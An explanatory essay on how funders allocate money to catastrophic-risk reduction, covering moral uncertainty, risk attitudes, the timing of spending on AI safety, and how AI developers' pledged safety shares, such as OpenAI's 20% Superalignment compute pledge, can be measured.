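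Newberry and Ord's criticisms of the other methods apply here too. Suppose the view that only people today matter is split into two slightly different versions, each with 30% confidence. The most likely theory is now the one about future generations, so My Favourite Theory sends all the money to alignment, although nothing important has changed. My Favourite Option avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

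Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account but needs an exchange rate between the two views. If complete success by the standards of the future-focused view is worth K times as much as complete success by the standards of the other, the shared programme wins when K is between about 0.4 and 6, and alignment wins when K is higher. With a K of a billion, alignment would win even if the funder gave the future-focused view only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. A parliament limits it because seats depend on the funder's confidence in each view and not on the stakes.

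But the outcome depends heavily on the parliament's rules. If a simple majority decided, the 60% side could insist on its favourite and would have no reason to compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) model the negotiation with formal bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament is more a family of methods than a single method.

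### Fear of bad outcomes and fear of making no difference

A funder with settled values may still be averse to risk. This can mean an aversion to bad outcomes in the world, whoever causes them, or a very different aversion to making no difference oneself.

Aversion to bad outcomes and aversion to making no difference can lead to opposite choices. Someone averse to bad outcomes will spend more to prevent extinction, the worst outcome. Someone averse to making no difference will avoid such work, because extinction probably won't happen anyway. If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' estimate, even a project that removed the entire risk would have a 99.6% chance of making no difference.

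Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that a purely benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it. In one of their examples, Jacinta wants to be the rescuer, so she jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah can, although he would do it better. She could avoid this mistake by comparing what would happen if she acted with what would happen if she didn't.

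Even that comparison can lead to odd preferences. Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon cares only about the difference he makes, he will hope for the severe landslide.

Jon's preference does no harm because he can't choose the landslide. But risk aversion about the difference one makes can be harmful, because it can lead someone to reject an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

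For example, suppose an outbreak is equally likely to start in the north or the south of a country. A medical stockpile currently in the south would save 10,000 people if the outbreak started there and nobody otherwise. If it were moved to the north, it would save 11,000 people if the outbreak started there and nobody otherwise. Moving it is clearly better, since an even chance of saving 10,000 people becomes an even chance of saving 11,000. But a funder who focuses on the difference her own decision makes may leave it in the south, because moving it has an even chance of leading to 10,000 more deaths.

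Greaves and colleagues also show that this kind of caution can be self-defeating when many people share it. Suppose 100 donors can each save one life for certain or fund one of 100 approaches to a vaccine. Exactly one approach will work, and it will save 1,000 people. Each donor who funds research has a 99% chance of achieving nothing, so cautious donors will each save one life, for a total of 100. If each had funded a different approach, they would have saved 1,000 people for certain.

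Another worry is that fear of doing harm leads to doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* notes that almost any project could backfire, sometimes in ways nobody can foresee. Acting and not acting may be equally likely to cause a tornado through some remote chain of events, but in different circumstances. Someone averse to making things worse will give more weight to the tornado that acting might cause than to the one it might prevent, and this counts against acting.

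Greaves and colleagues claim only that these preferences aren't an expression of benevolence. They leave open whether other considerations, such as wanting a meaningful life, could justify them. Their claim still matters for a funder whose stated aim is to help others as much as possible.

### How risk attitudes change the ranking

The research group Rethink Priorities has modelled how different attitudes to risk affect the choice between causes, in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* and related reports. It uses two formal theories alongside expected value:

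- Risk-weighted expected utility reduces the weight given to the chance of a good result. With two possible outcomes, the value is worst + r(p) × (best − worst), where p is the chance of the best outcome and r(p) is smaller than p. If r(p) = p², an even chance of saving 1,000 people or nobody counts as 250 lives instead of 500.
- Weighted linear utility takes an average in which bad outcomes get extra weight. If saving nobody gets double weight, the same gamble counts as 333 lives.

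A funder can apply either formula to the state of the world or to their own contribution, and the choice can reverse the ranking of causes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* compares help for insects, which are very numerous but may not be sentient, with help for chickens and people. Aversion to bad outcomes strengthens the case for insects, because they may be suffering in enormous numbers. Aversion to making no difference weakens it, because insects may feel nothing, in which case the money would be wasted. Ambiguity aversion also weakens it, because the probability that insects are sentient is so uncertain.

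Suppose there is a 10% chance that insects are sentient. A grant would relieve 100 units of suffering if they are, and the same money would relieve 5 units among chickens for certain. The insect grant relieves 10 units on average. With r(p) = p², it counts as 19 units for someone averse to bad outcomes and 1 unit for someone averse to making no difference. The first person would therefore value the insect grant nearly four times as much as the chicken grant, while the second would value it a fifth as much.

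Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that the best existential risk projects often differ between risk models, though there is some overlap. Rethink Priorities therefore plans to look for options that do well under several theories. Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are one such option if only the next few generations count.

A commenter on *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* questions whether risk aversion makes sense here. In economics, people avoid financial risk because each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them than the last. That reason doesn't apply to saving lives, since the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. Defenders of the models need to argue that it is reasonable to care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average.

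### Hits and tiny probabilities

Coefficient Giving aims to maximise expected value and has no built-in preference for safe grants. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats a grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as no better than an equally expensive one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. This approach accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. In 2016, the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, was already willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail".

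Coefficient's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and the March of Dimes' support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Its own successes include David Baker's protein design laboratory, which it began funding on a large scale in 2017. The laboratory's work helped earn Baker a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient also lists disappointments, such as the advocacy for pandemic preparedness it funded after Covid-19, when most of the proposed government funding never came through. Coefficient picked its successes with hindsight, so they don't show how often bold grants succeed.

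How often grants succeed affects what a funder can learn as well as its impact. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, 50 grants have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, 50 grants have only about a 40% chance, so a funder who sees no successes can't tell bad luck from bad judgement. Coefficient also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favor safer grants.

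Always maximizing expected value can mean choosing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain, smaller one. Suppose one $1 million grant saves 200 people for certain, and another has a one-in-a-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of securing a future with 10²⁰ lives. The second grant saves 100,000 people on average, so it has the higher expected value. Claiming that the future could hold 10²⁵ lives would strengthen the case for it further, even without better evidence that the grant would work.

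One response is to correct the estimate for regression toward the mean, which shrinks it greatly here because nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Another is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, but the result then depends on how the funder groups decisions. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a grant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe counts for nothing, but a package of 100 such grants counts in full because its chance is about 1 in 1,000.

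Separate budgets and moral parliaments limit the damage, because proponents of one worldview can't take over the whole budget by claiming higher stakes. These methods don't help within a worldview, where a funder could still spend the entire catastrophic risk budget on the project with the most extravagant claims.

### Pandemic preparedness or a long shot on alignment

Suppose a funder has $50 million, enough for one of two projects. A pandemic preparedness programme has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people. An alignment project has a 1% chance of solving a central problem, and a solution would cut the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people from 0.4% to 0.3%. A solution would save 8 million people on average, so the project would save 80,000 on average. But the project has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction.

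The table gives the value of each project in lives, using r(p) = p² for risk aversion.

| View | Pandemic programme | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting people alive today | 9,900 | 80,000 |
| Expected value, if extinction counts 100 times as much | 9,900 | 8 million |
| Averse to bad outcomes | 9,700 | 159,000 |
| Averse to making no difference, where "a difference" means preventing extinction | 9,800 | Less than 1 |
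| Averse to making no difference, where "a difference" means solving the problem | 9,800 | 800 |
| Averse to ambiguity, if the chance of a solution could be as low as 0.05% | 9,900 | 4,000 |

Weighted linear utility gives much the same result as the third row if extinction gets double weight. Aversion to bad outcomes makes alignment about 16 times as good as the pandemic programme, up from eight times with no risk aversion. Aversion to making no difference puts the pandemic programme ahead by a factor of about 12 or 12,000, depending on what counts as a difference.

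Rounding down has a similar problem. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would count the 1% chance of a solution but not the 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. People act on much smaller risks in everyday life. They wear seat belts even though, at the rate of road deaths given earlier for Americans, the risk of dying in a car accident on any one day is about 1 in 4 million.

Disagreement about future generations doesn't affect the choice here, because delegates for people alive today and delegates for future generations would both vote for alignment in a moral parliament. Delegates who distrust speculative estimates or want to be sure of making a difference would vote for the pandemic programme. Coefficient's worldviews don't help choose between the projects either, because both fit the one about catastrophic risk. The pandemic programme could also apply for global health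 money, where it would compete with malaria charities instead of alignment research.

A funder who maximises expected value mainly needs to know whether the 1% estimate is right. If the true chance of solving the alignment problem is below about 1 in 800, the pandemic programme saves more people alive today. The estimate could easily be that far off, since there is no record of solved alignment problems to check it against. If the funder cares about future generations and counts extinction as 100 times worse, the pandemic programme is the better choice only if the chance is below about 1 in 80,000, so the funder can accept a much less reliable estimate.

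## Spending now or later

A funder who can't tell whether an alignment project has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of success could invest the $50 million for a few years, earn a return, and decide when the evidence is better. But the catastrophe might happen first, or other donors might already have paid for the best projects.

### What decides the timing

Five things determine whether money does more good now or later:

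- Investment returns make the budget larger.
- The money may come too late, either because the catastrophe has happened or because some decisive event, such as the arrival of AI that outperforms people at almost everything, has settled the outcome.
- The funder will know more later about which risks are serious and which projects work.
- Returns diminish within each year. An organisation that can use $5 million a year for four years may waste much of a single $20 million.
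- Other funders may spend more or less in future, which changes what is left to fund.

If returns within each year are logarithmic, a dollar held for T years does as much good as this many dollars spent today:

(1 + r)^T × (1 − p) × k ÷ g

Here r is the annual return, p is the chance that the money comes too late, k is how many times more good a dollar does thanks to better knowledge, and g is how many times larger the field's annual funding has become. Waiting is better if the result is above 1.

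Suppose a funder invests $10 million for two years at a 10% annual return, ending with $12.1 million. If there is a 20% chance that the money will come too late to help, its expected value falls to about $9.7 million. If the field's funding has also doubled by then, so that the next dollar does half as much good, waiting does only as much expected good as spending about $4.8 million today.

| Assumptions changed | What $10m held for two years is worth today |
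|---|---|
| None | $4.8m |
| Investments earn 30% a year | $6.8m |
| No chance of coming too late | $6.1m |
| The field's funding stays the same | $9.7m |
| The field's funding stays the same, with a 10% chance of coming too late | $10.9m |
| The field's funding halves | $19.4m |
| Better knowledge triples the good each dollar does | $14.5m |

The choice between spending now and waiting depends most on how much the field grows. If funding shrank by just over 3% instead of doubling, waiting would be better. If funding does double, waiting would be as good as spending now only if the funder's investments earned 58% a year, or if the funder learned enough to do slightly more than twice as much good per dollar.

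The 20% is also harder to estimate than it looks, because even money spent today can come too late. A project that takes three years to produce results fails if the decisive event comes within three years. Starting it two years later means it also fails if the event comes between three and five years from now, and those are the only cases in which the delay matters.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries and giving it when it can do the most good. At a 7% annual return, $1 million grows to about $868 million in a century. A donor who cares equally about people in every century therefore needs a good reason to spend the money now.

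Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with the standard problem of someone who spends a fixed budget over an unlimited time. The best share of the remaining budget to spend each year is

[δ + (γ − 1) × r] ÷ γ

where r is the return on investments, δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how fast marginal value falls as spending rises. For logarithmic returns γ is 1, so the best share is simply δ. The investment return drops out because a higher return makes waiting more attractive but also makes the spender richer. If marginal value falls only with the square root of spending, γ is 0.5. With a 5% return and a 2% discount rate, the formula then gives a negative number, which means that there is always something to gain from waiting longer.

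Most causes have several funders, and some are more patient than others. In a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement that Trammell cites, 44% of those who answered did not discount the future at all, while 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year. He shows that even small differences in patience can lead to extreme behaviour. Suppose an impatient funder has $10 million and wants four-fifths of all spending to happen this year, while a patient one has $5 million and wants equal spending this year and next. Ignoring interest, the impatient funder spends everything this year, and the patient one saves everything for next year because $10 million is already more than she wants spent this year.

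This is why Trammell defends donors whom critics accuse of hoarding money in charitable investment accounts. A 2021 US bill would have required such accounts to pay out sooner. Trammell calculates that a minimum payout can be almost as bad as confiscation for an unusually patient donor who controls a tiny share of a cause's funding.

80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* lists several dangers of waiting. Humanity might destroy itself before a philanthropic trust spends anything, or people might become so rich that there is little left for philanthropy to do. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that if poor people were given $10 billion today and invested it at 7%, they would earn as much as a foundation investing it for them. That objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, since many of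 the people who would benefit haven't been born. But there is also less evidence that waiting does more good for catastrophic risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

For AI, Trammell's formula can justify spending quickly. If money for AI safety becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, the discount rate should include the chance of arrival each year. A 50% chance within twelve years is about 6% a year, and a 50% chance within four years is about 16%. With logarithmic returns, the formula implies spending those same percentages of the budget each year, before counting any other reason to spend sooner.

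Patient funders are also supposed to wait for moments when their money is unusually valuable. Trammell doubted that Covid-19 was such a moment, according to 80,000 Hours, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay for the response. AI risk is a better candidate, since the harm could be permanent and governments have spent little to prevent it.

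A funder has less reason to hurry on pandemics and nuclear war if the risk is the same every year. Ord's estimate of a 3.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century works out to only about 0.03% a year. But if AI soon makes such pandemics easier to cause, protection over the next few years is worth more than protection later, and a funder who saves the money until 2035 can't use it to provide that earlier protection.

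### Which work to do first

The best time to act also depends on the kind of work. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to do work late and four to do it early. The reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making a certain type of AI safer may find that developers have moved on to another type, or would have solved the problem anyway.

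His reasons for acting early apply mostly to work that makes later work better:

- Course setting, such as working out which risks to prioritise, is worth more the longer people follow the improved course.
- Self-improvement, such as training staff or making an organisation less likely to collapse, pays off every year afterwards.
- Growth can compound. Ord thought an early hour spent on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.
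- Some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before it, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

He was least sure about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He roughly estimated that specialised research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. Some early research would still be useful for finding out whether a risk was real or for giving the field academic standing.

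Ord wrote this when a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI. With some 25 years to go, it made sense to recruit people first and leave most of the technical work for later. If human-level AI is expected sooner, the same reasoning supports doing the technical work now. Doing it now also fits the rise in returns to technical research that Coefficient Giving was slow to notice in 2024.

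### A model of AI safety spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of the problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can save money or spend it on two things:

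- Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models.
- Influence is control over how others develop AGI, through laws or personal connections, for example.

Savings M grow at the rate r and shrink with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I:

change in M per year = r × M − x_R − x_I

Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence, which together determine how prepared the world is. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more research. Both stocks lose value over time, but influence loses it much faster, with a half-life of about three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

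The chance of success, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness. A little preparation achieves almost nothing when the world is very unprepared, more preparation then helps a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t and d is a discount rate for other disasters, set at 2% a year. A computer then searches for the best schedule. The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

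| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5% |

The dates are medians, and the figures for the hard case with later dates are especially approximate, since Cook and Corlouer give values from 5% to 9% for them. The assumed date matters most when safety is hard, because a funder with decades left can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve, while one with eight years has to spend right away.

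When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% a year afterwards. All these rates are higher than what funders were spending in 2022, which he and Corlouer thought was at most 3%.

Funders lose value by spending either too quickly or too slowly, but spending too slowly seems to be worse. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compares a funder who plans for medium AI timelines with one who plans for short timelines. Correcting the first funder's plan raises the value achieved by 40% if timelines are actually short, while correcting the second's raises it by 20% if they are actually longer.

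The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for only five minutes. Its starting capital of $4 billion was based on a total for the effective altruism movement that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the month after the model came out. The model leaves out research that others would fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI.

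One commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2% yearly chance of some other disaster was far too high, and also objected to a second version of the model, in which spending on direct work peaks after the most likely date for AGI. The peak comes that late because the movement is assumed to grow faster than the chance of AGI declines. The result is mathematically consistent, but it shows how much an optimistic growth rate can change the answer.

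### How forecasts have moved

When Cook and Corlouer published their model, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2040. Forecast dates have since moved much earlier, though not steadily. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost every intellectual task. Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was once 2027.

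Opinion about AI timelines shifts faster than these medians do. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how experts' forecasts lengthened during 2025, then shortened after much better coding agents appeared at the end of the year. Wiblin warns that the tests showing the fastest progress use well-specified software tasks, while AI still struggles with messier work such as running a shop. In July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

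In the model, the best rate depends on how far away the date is. In 2022, the dates in the 2030 and 2040 columns were eight and eighteen years away. Ord's median was twelve years away in 2026, so for medium difficulty the best rate would fall between 12% and 30% a year. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, sooner than any case in the table.

The OpenAI Foundation's first-year goal of $1 billion was about 0.6% of its assets. The comparison is loose because much of its giving is for disease research and almost all of its wealth is tied up in OpenAI. But if it set aside just 5% of its assets for AI safety and spent 5% of that each year, it would give about $420 million annually, compared with the $250 million that Manifund expected for 2026.

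Ord points out that slow projects, such as founding a field, training students or writing a book, can still be worthwhile when AI timelines are short. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that has a one-in-five chance of arriving too late and so keeps 80% of its expected value. He favours extra work aimed at early dates, since the world is least prepared for them, but suspects that people in AI safety already do so much of it that they are betting on an early date.

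### The expected wave of money

The two-year example assumed that the field's funding would double. That could easily happen if staff and investors at AI companies give away part of their new wealth (Anthropic's founders, for instance, have pledged 80% of theirs). *The third wave of American philanthropy*, a May 2026 analysis, estimates that new donors could aim to give $37 billion a year, assuming they spend 10% of their wealth annually. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the total would be around $100 billion a year. Americans currently give about $600 billion a year to all causes.

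Catastrophic risk reduction would get only part of this $37 billion, but less than 5% of it would double the field's philanthropic budgets for 2026, which came to about $1.7 billion.

A donor who expects others to give much more later should usually give before they do. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of its budget this year but only about 1% next year. This is the reverse of Trammell's usual case, in which other funders spend too early and a patient donor should wait.

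A commenter on Kaufman's post found a large drop in marginal value surprising, because the biggest funders should already have moved money from well-funded years to poorly funded ones. If Coefficient Giving expects the wave of funding and spends faster, it funds some of the opportunities that made early giving attractive, so a small donor gains less by hurrying.

The donations may also arrive late or be small. The Next Web reports that Berger expects roughly $40 billion a year, but that this depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. Anthropic had published its prospectus by October 2026, so the most sceptical guesses in the comments on Kaufman's post look too pessimistic. But a listing doesn't oblige anyone to donate, and commenters noted that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall.

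### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving listed three reasons to spend faster. Many experts, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. New donors may soon arrive, and they will need capable organisations to fund. Those organisations have to start growing before the new money comes.

The three reasons are stronger together than any of them is alone. If early grants create organisations that can use later money well, they increase the value of later gifts. This is Ord's argument for early growth, with a deadline of a few years instead of decades. Expected new money would be a poor reason for Coefficient to give more if its grants only replaced gifts that others would make later.

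Coefficient changed its procedures to match. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter, and proposals clearly above the funding bar skip some steps. Grantmakers encourage strong organisations to ask for more money, including bigger budgets for compute and salaries. Coefficient also created a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams continue to prepare for a range of later dates.

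Faster giving could waste money. If a field is short of skilled people, higher salaries may only move researchers between charities at greater expense. Higher salaries do more good when they attract people from AI companies or other fields, as Coefficient intends. Coefficient says it still rejects many good proposals, but outsiders can't judge from this how much its standards have changed.

Spending faster also weakens scrutiny, but delay reduces what the money is worth. In the two-year example, money loses about 30% of its value each year, so it loses about 6% in two months. An extra two-month review is worthwhile only if it makes the average grant more than 6% better, for instance by catching one worthless grant in every fifteen. Many reviews wouldn't improve grants that much, especially since they also take up scarce staff time. A review that stops a harmful grant is worth much more, so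 it makes sense to simplify approval for ordinary research and keep it slower for political campaigns or projects that might speed up dangerous AI.

Large early grants may also tie the field to ideas that turn out to be wrong. Cook guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. People who build careers and institutions around one approach can be slow to abandon it, and new donors may fund whichever organisations are already large. Paying in stages limits the damage. For example, $52 million of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution depends on hiring and on how much compute it needs. General skills and flexible organisations are also safer investments than a single line of research because they can be redirected to a better idea.

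The field has expanded before in expectation of new wealth. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how the mood in effective altruism changed in 2022 as money became plentiful, just before FTX collapsed. The wealth expected now depends on AI companies' share prices, so a crash could reduce many donors' giving at the same time, just after the organisations they fund had doubled their staff. Coefficient can protect organisations by promising several years of funding, as it has for Epoch AI, but it then can't spend that money on better ideas that appear later.

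## Fixed safety shares inside AI developers

Every few months, a safety team inside an AI company has to compete for chips with colleagues who serve customers or train the next model. Some people therefore want developers to commit to a fixed safety share, meaning a set fraction of their budget, compute or staff for safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of some of its compute to safety research, and a group of prominent scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. How much a fixed share provides depends on the total it is taken from and which work counts as safety.

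### Percentages of what

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If safety researchers used $300 million of compute (an invented figure), that would be 5.1% of the $5.93 billion and 3.4% of the total bill.

Safety's share of total compute can also change when a company's priorities don't. A developer that always gave safety 5% of its research compute, and otherwise divided its chips as Anthropic did, would have given safety 2.6% of all its compute in the first half of 2025 and 3.3% a year later, because serving customers took up less of the total.

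*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that puts 50% of its compute into capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety's share is therefore about 9% of the compute used for research. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of what any company devotes to safety research.

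Safety's share of a company's staff can differ greatly from its share of compute. A researcher who studies small models may use a hundredth as much compute as a colleague on a large training run, so a company could assign 10% of its researchers to safety and give them 1% of its chips. Publications are an even weaker guide to how much of a company's work is on safety. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their papers than of their work.

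### Which work counts

One possible test is whether a company that cared only about profit would do the same work. This test is hard to apply, as three common activities show.

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't intend. It also makes the model worth paying for, so a profit-seeking company would do most of this training anyway. When the nonprofit Future of Life Institute surveys companies for its *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), it classes this training as "immediate product safety", along with blocking attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. It puts forward-looking research, such as building a misaligned model to study it, in a separate category.

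Securing model weights reduces the risk that criminals or hostile governments will steal a dangerous model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. If a company spends $100 million on security and would have spent $40 million for commercial reasons alone, only the other $60 million is an extra contribution to safety. Outsiders can't observe how much the company would have spent anyway, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

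Evaluations required for release reduce risk only if a bad result changes what the company does. If a law already requires them, counting them towards a safety share lets a company meet part of its target without doing anything new. Their cost also rises with the number of models released, so a company could raise its safety share just by releasing more often.

The table shows how much these choices matter for a hypothetical developer. The developer has 4,000 staff, half of them technical, and $9 billion of compute, including $6 billion for research and development (R&D). Forward-looking safety research has 80 staff and $120 million of compute, release evaluations have 40 staff and $60 million, security has 120 staff and almost no compute, and instruction training has 100 staff and $420 million.

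| What counts as safety | Of all staff | Of technical staff | Of all compute | Of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking research only | 2% | 4% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Also release evaluations | 3% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Also securing weights | 6% | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| Also instruction training | 8.5% | 17% | 6.7% | 10% |

The company could truthfully report a safety share anywhere from 1.3% to 17%. It could meet a requirement of 10% of R&D compute by relabelling work it already does.

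### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

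The announcement was ambiguous about who would get this compute. OpenAI introduced the new team in the opening lines and promised 20% to "this effort". Further down, it called the team its main bet but said it expected many teams to contribute. The announcement was clearer that the compute was for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional.

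Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. They could in principle have continued the same work there, but it became harder for outsiders to tell how much compute that work received.

A few days after the resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. His half-dozen sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity, but leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests too. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

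Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the team's start.

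In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. The pledge covered only computing resources "secured to date", but the senators' letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), left out those words, which made the pledge sound much larger. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep the promise.

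OpenAI replied that it would keep its 20% commitment over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. This fits the 2023 statement that many teams would contribute, but it widens the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. Safety work on ChatGPT that OpenAI had once described as additional to the commitment could now count towards the 20%.

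Tech Brew reports that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power would be even smaller. For example, if newer chips did three times as much work as the old ones, 2% of the chips would provide only about 0.7% of the computing power.

### What the wording allowed

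Kahn's source said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years followed by most of the total in the fourth.

If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, enough for the first year, and its use then tripled every year, it would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over four years, or 4,000 in total. The table illustrates the difference by giving safety's share of the compute used each year.

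| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| An amount equal to a fifth of the original 100 units, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of all compute used each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

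Under these readings, safety gets 20, 20, 80 and 800 units. The senators' wording is closest to the last, which gives safety 40 times as much as the first.

A share of 1–2% in the first year is well below an even spread, but OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the compute at the end. It could even have provided nothing for three years and then delivered all 20 units with 0.7% of its fourth-year compute. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can show before then that the company has broken the literal promise, although refusing the team's requests was hard to reconcile with the priority it had announced.

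The word "secured" is also vague. If OpenAI had already signed contracts in 2023 for another 300 units to arrive later, a fifth of what it had secured would be 80 units instead of 20.

Compute is less useful to safety researchers when it arrives late, even if the total is the same. Compute that arrives in the fourth year can't make the models of the first three years safer. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more of those risks.

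A promise that outsiders could check would leave much less room for interpretation. For example, a company could commit to using 10% of its R&D compute each quarter for the types of work on a published list, measure that share by computing done rather than by chips, and let an auditor see the records.

### The call for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published the paper in 2024. Its argument has four main premises:

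- AI systems that outperform people across many critical fields may arrive within this decade or the next, and could cause catastrophes that nobody can reverse.
- Safety receives little attention, with an estimated 1–3% of AI publications.
- Larger and more capable models are unlikely to solve the safety problems on their own.
- Preparing too early costs far less than being unprepared.

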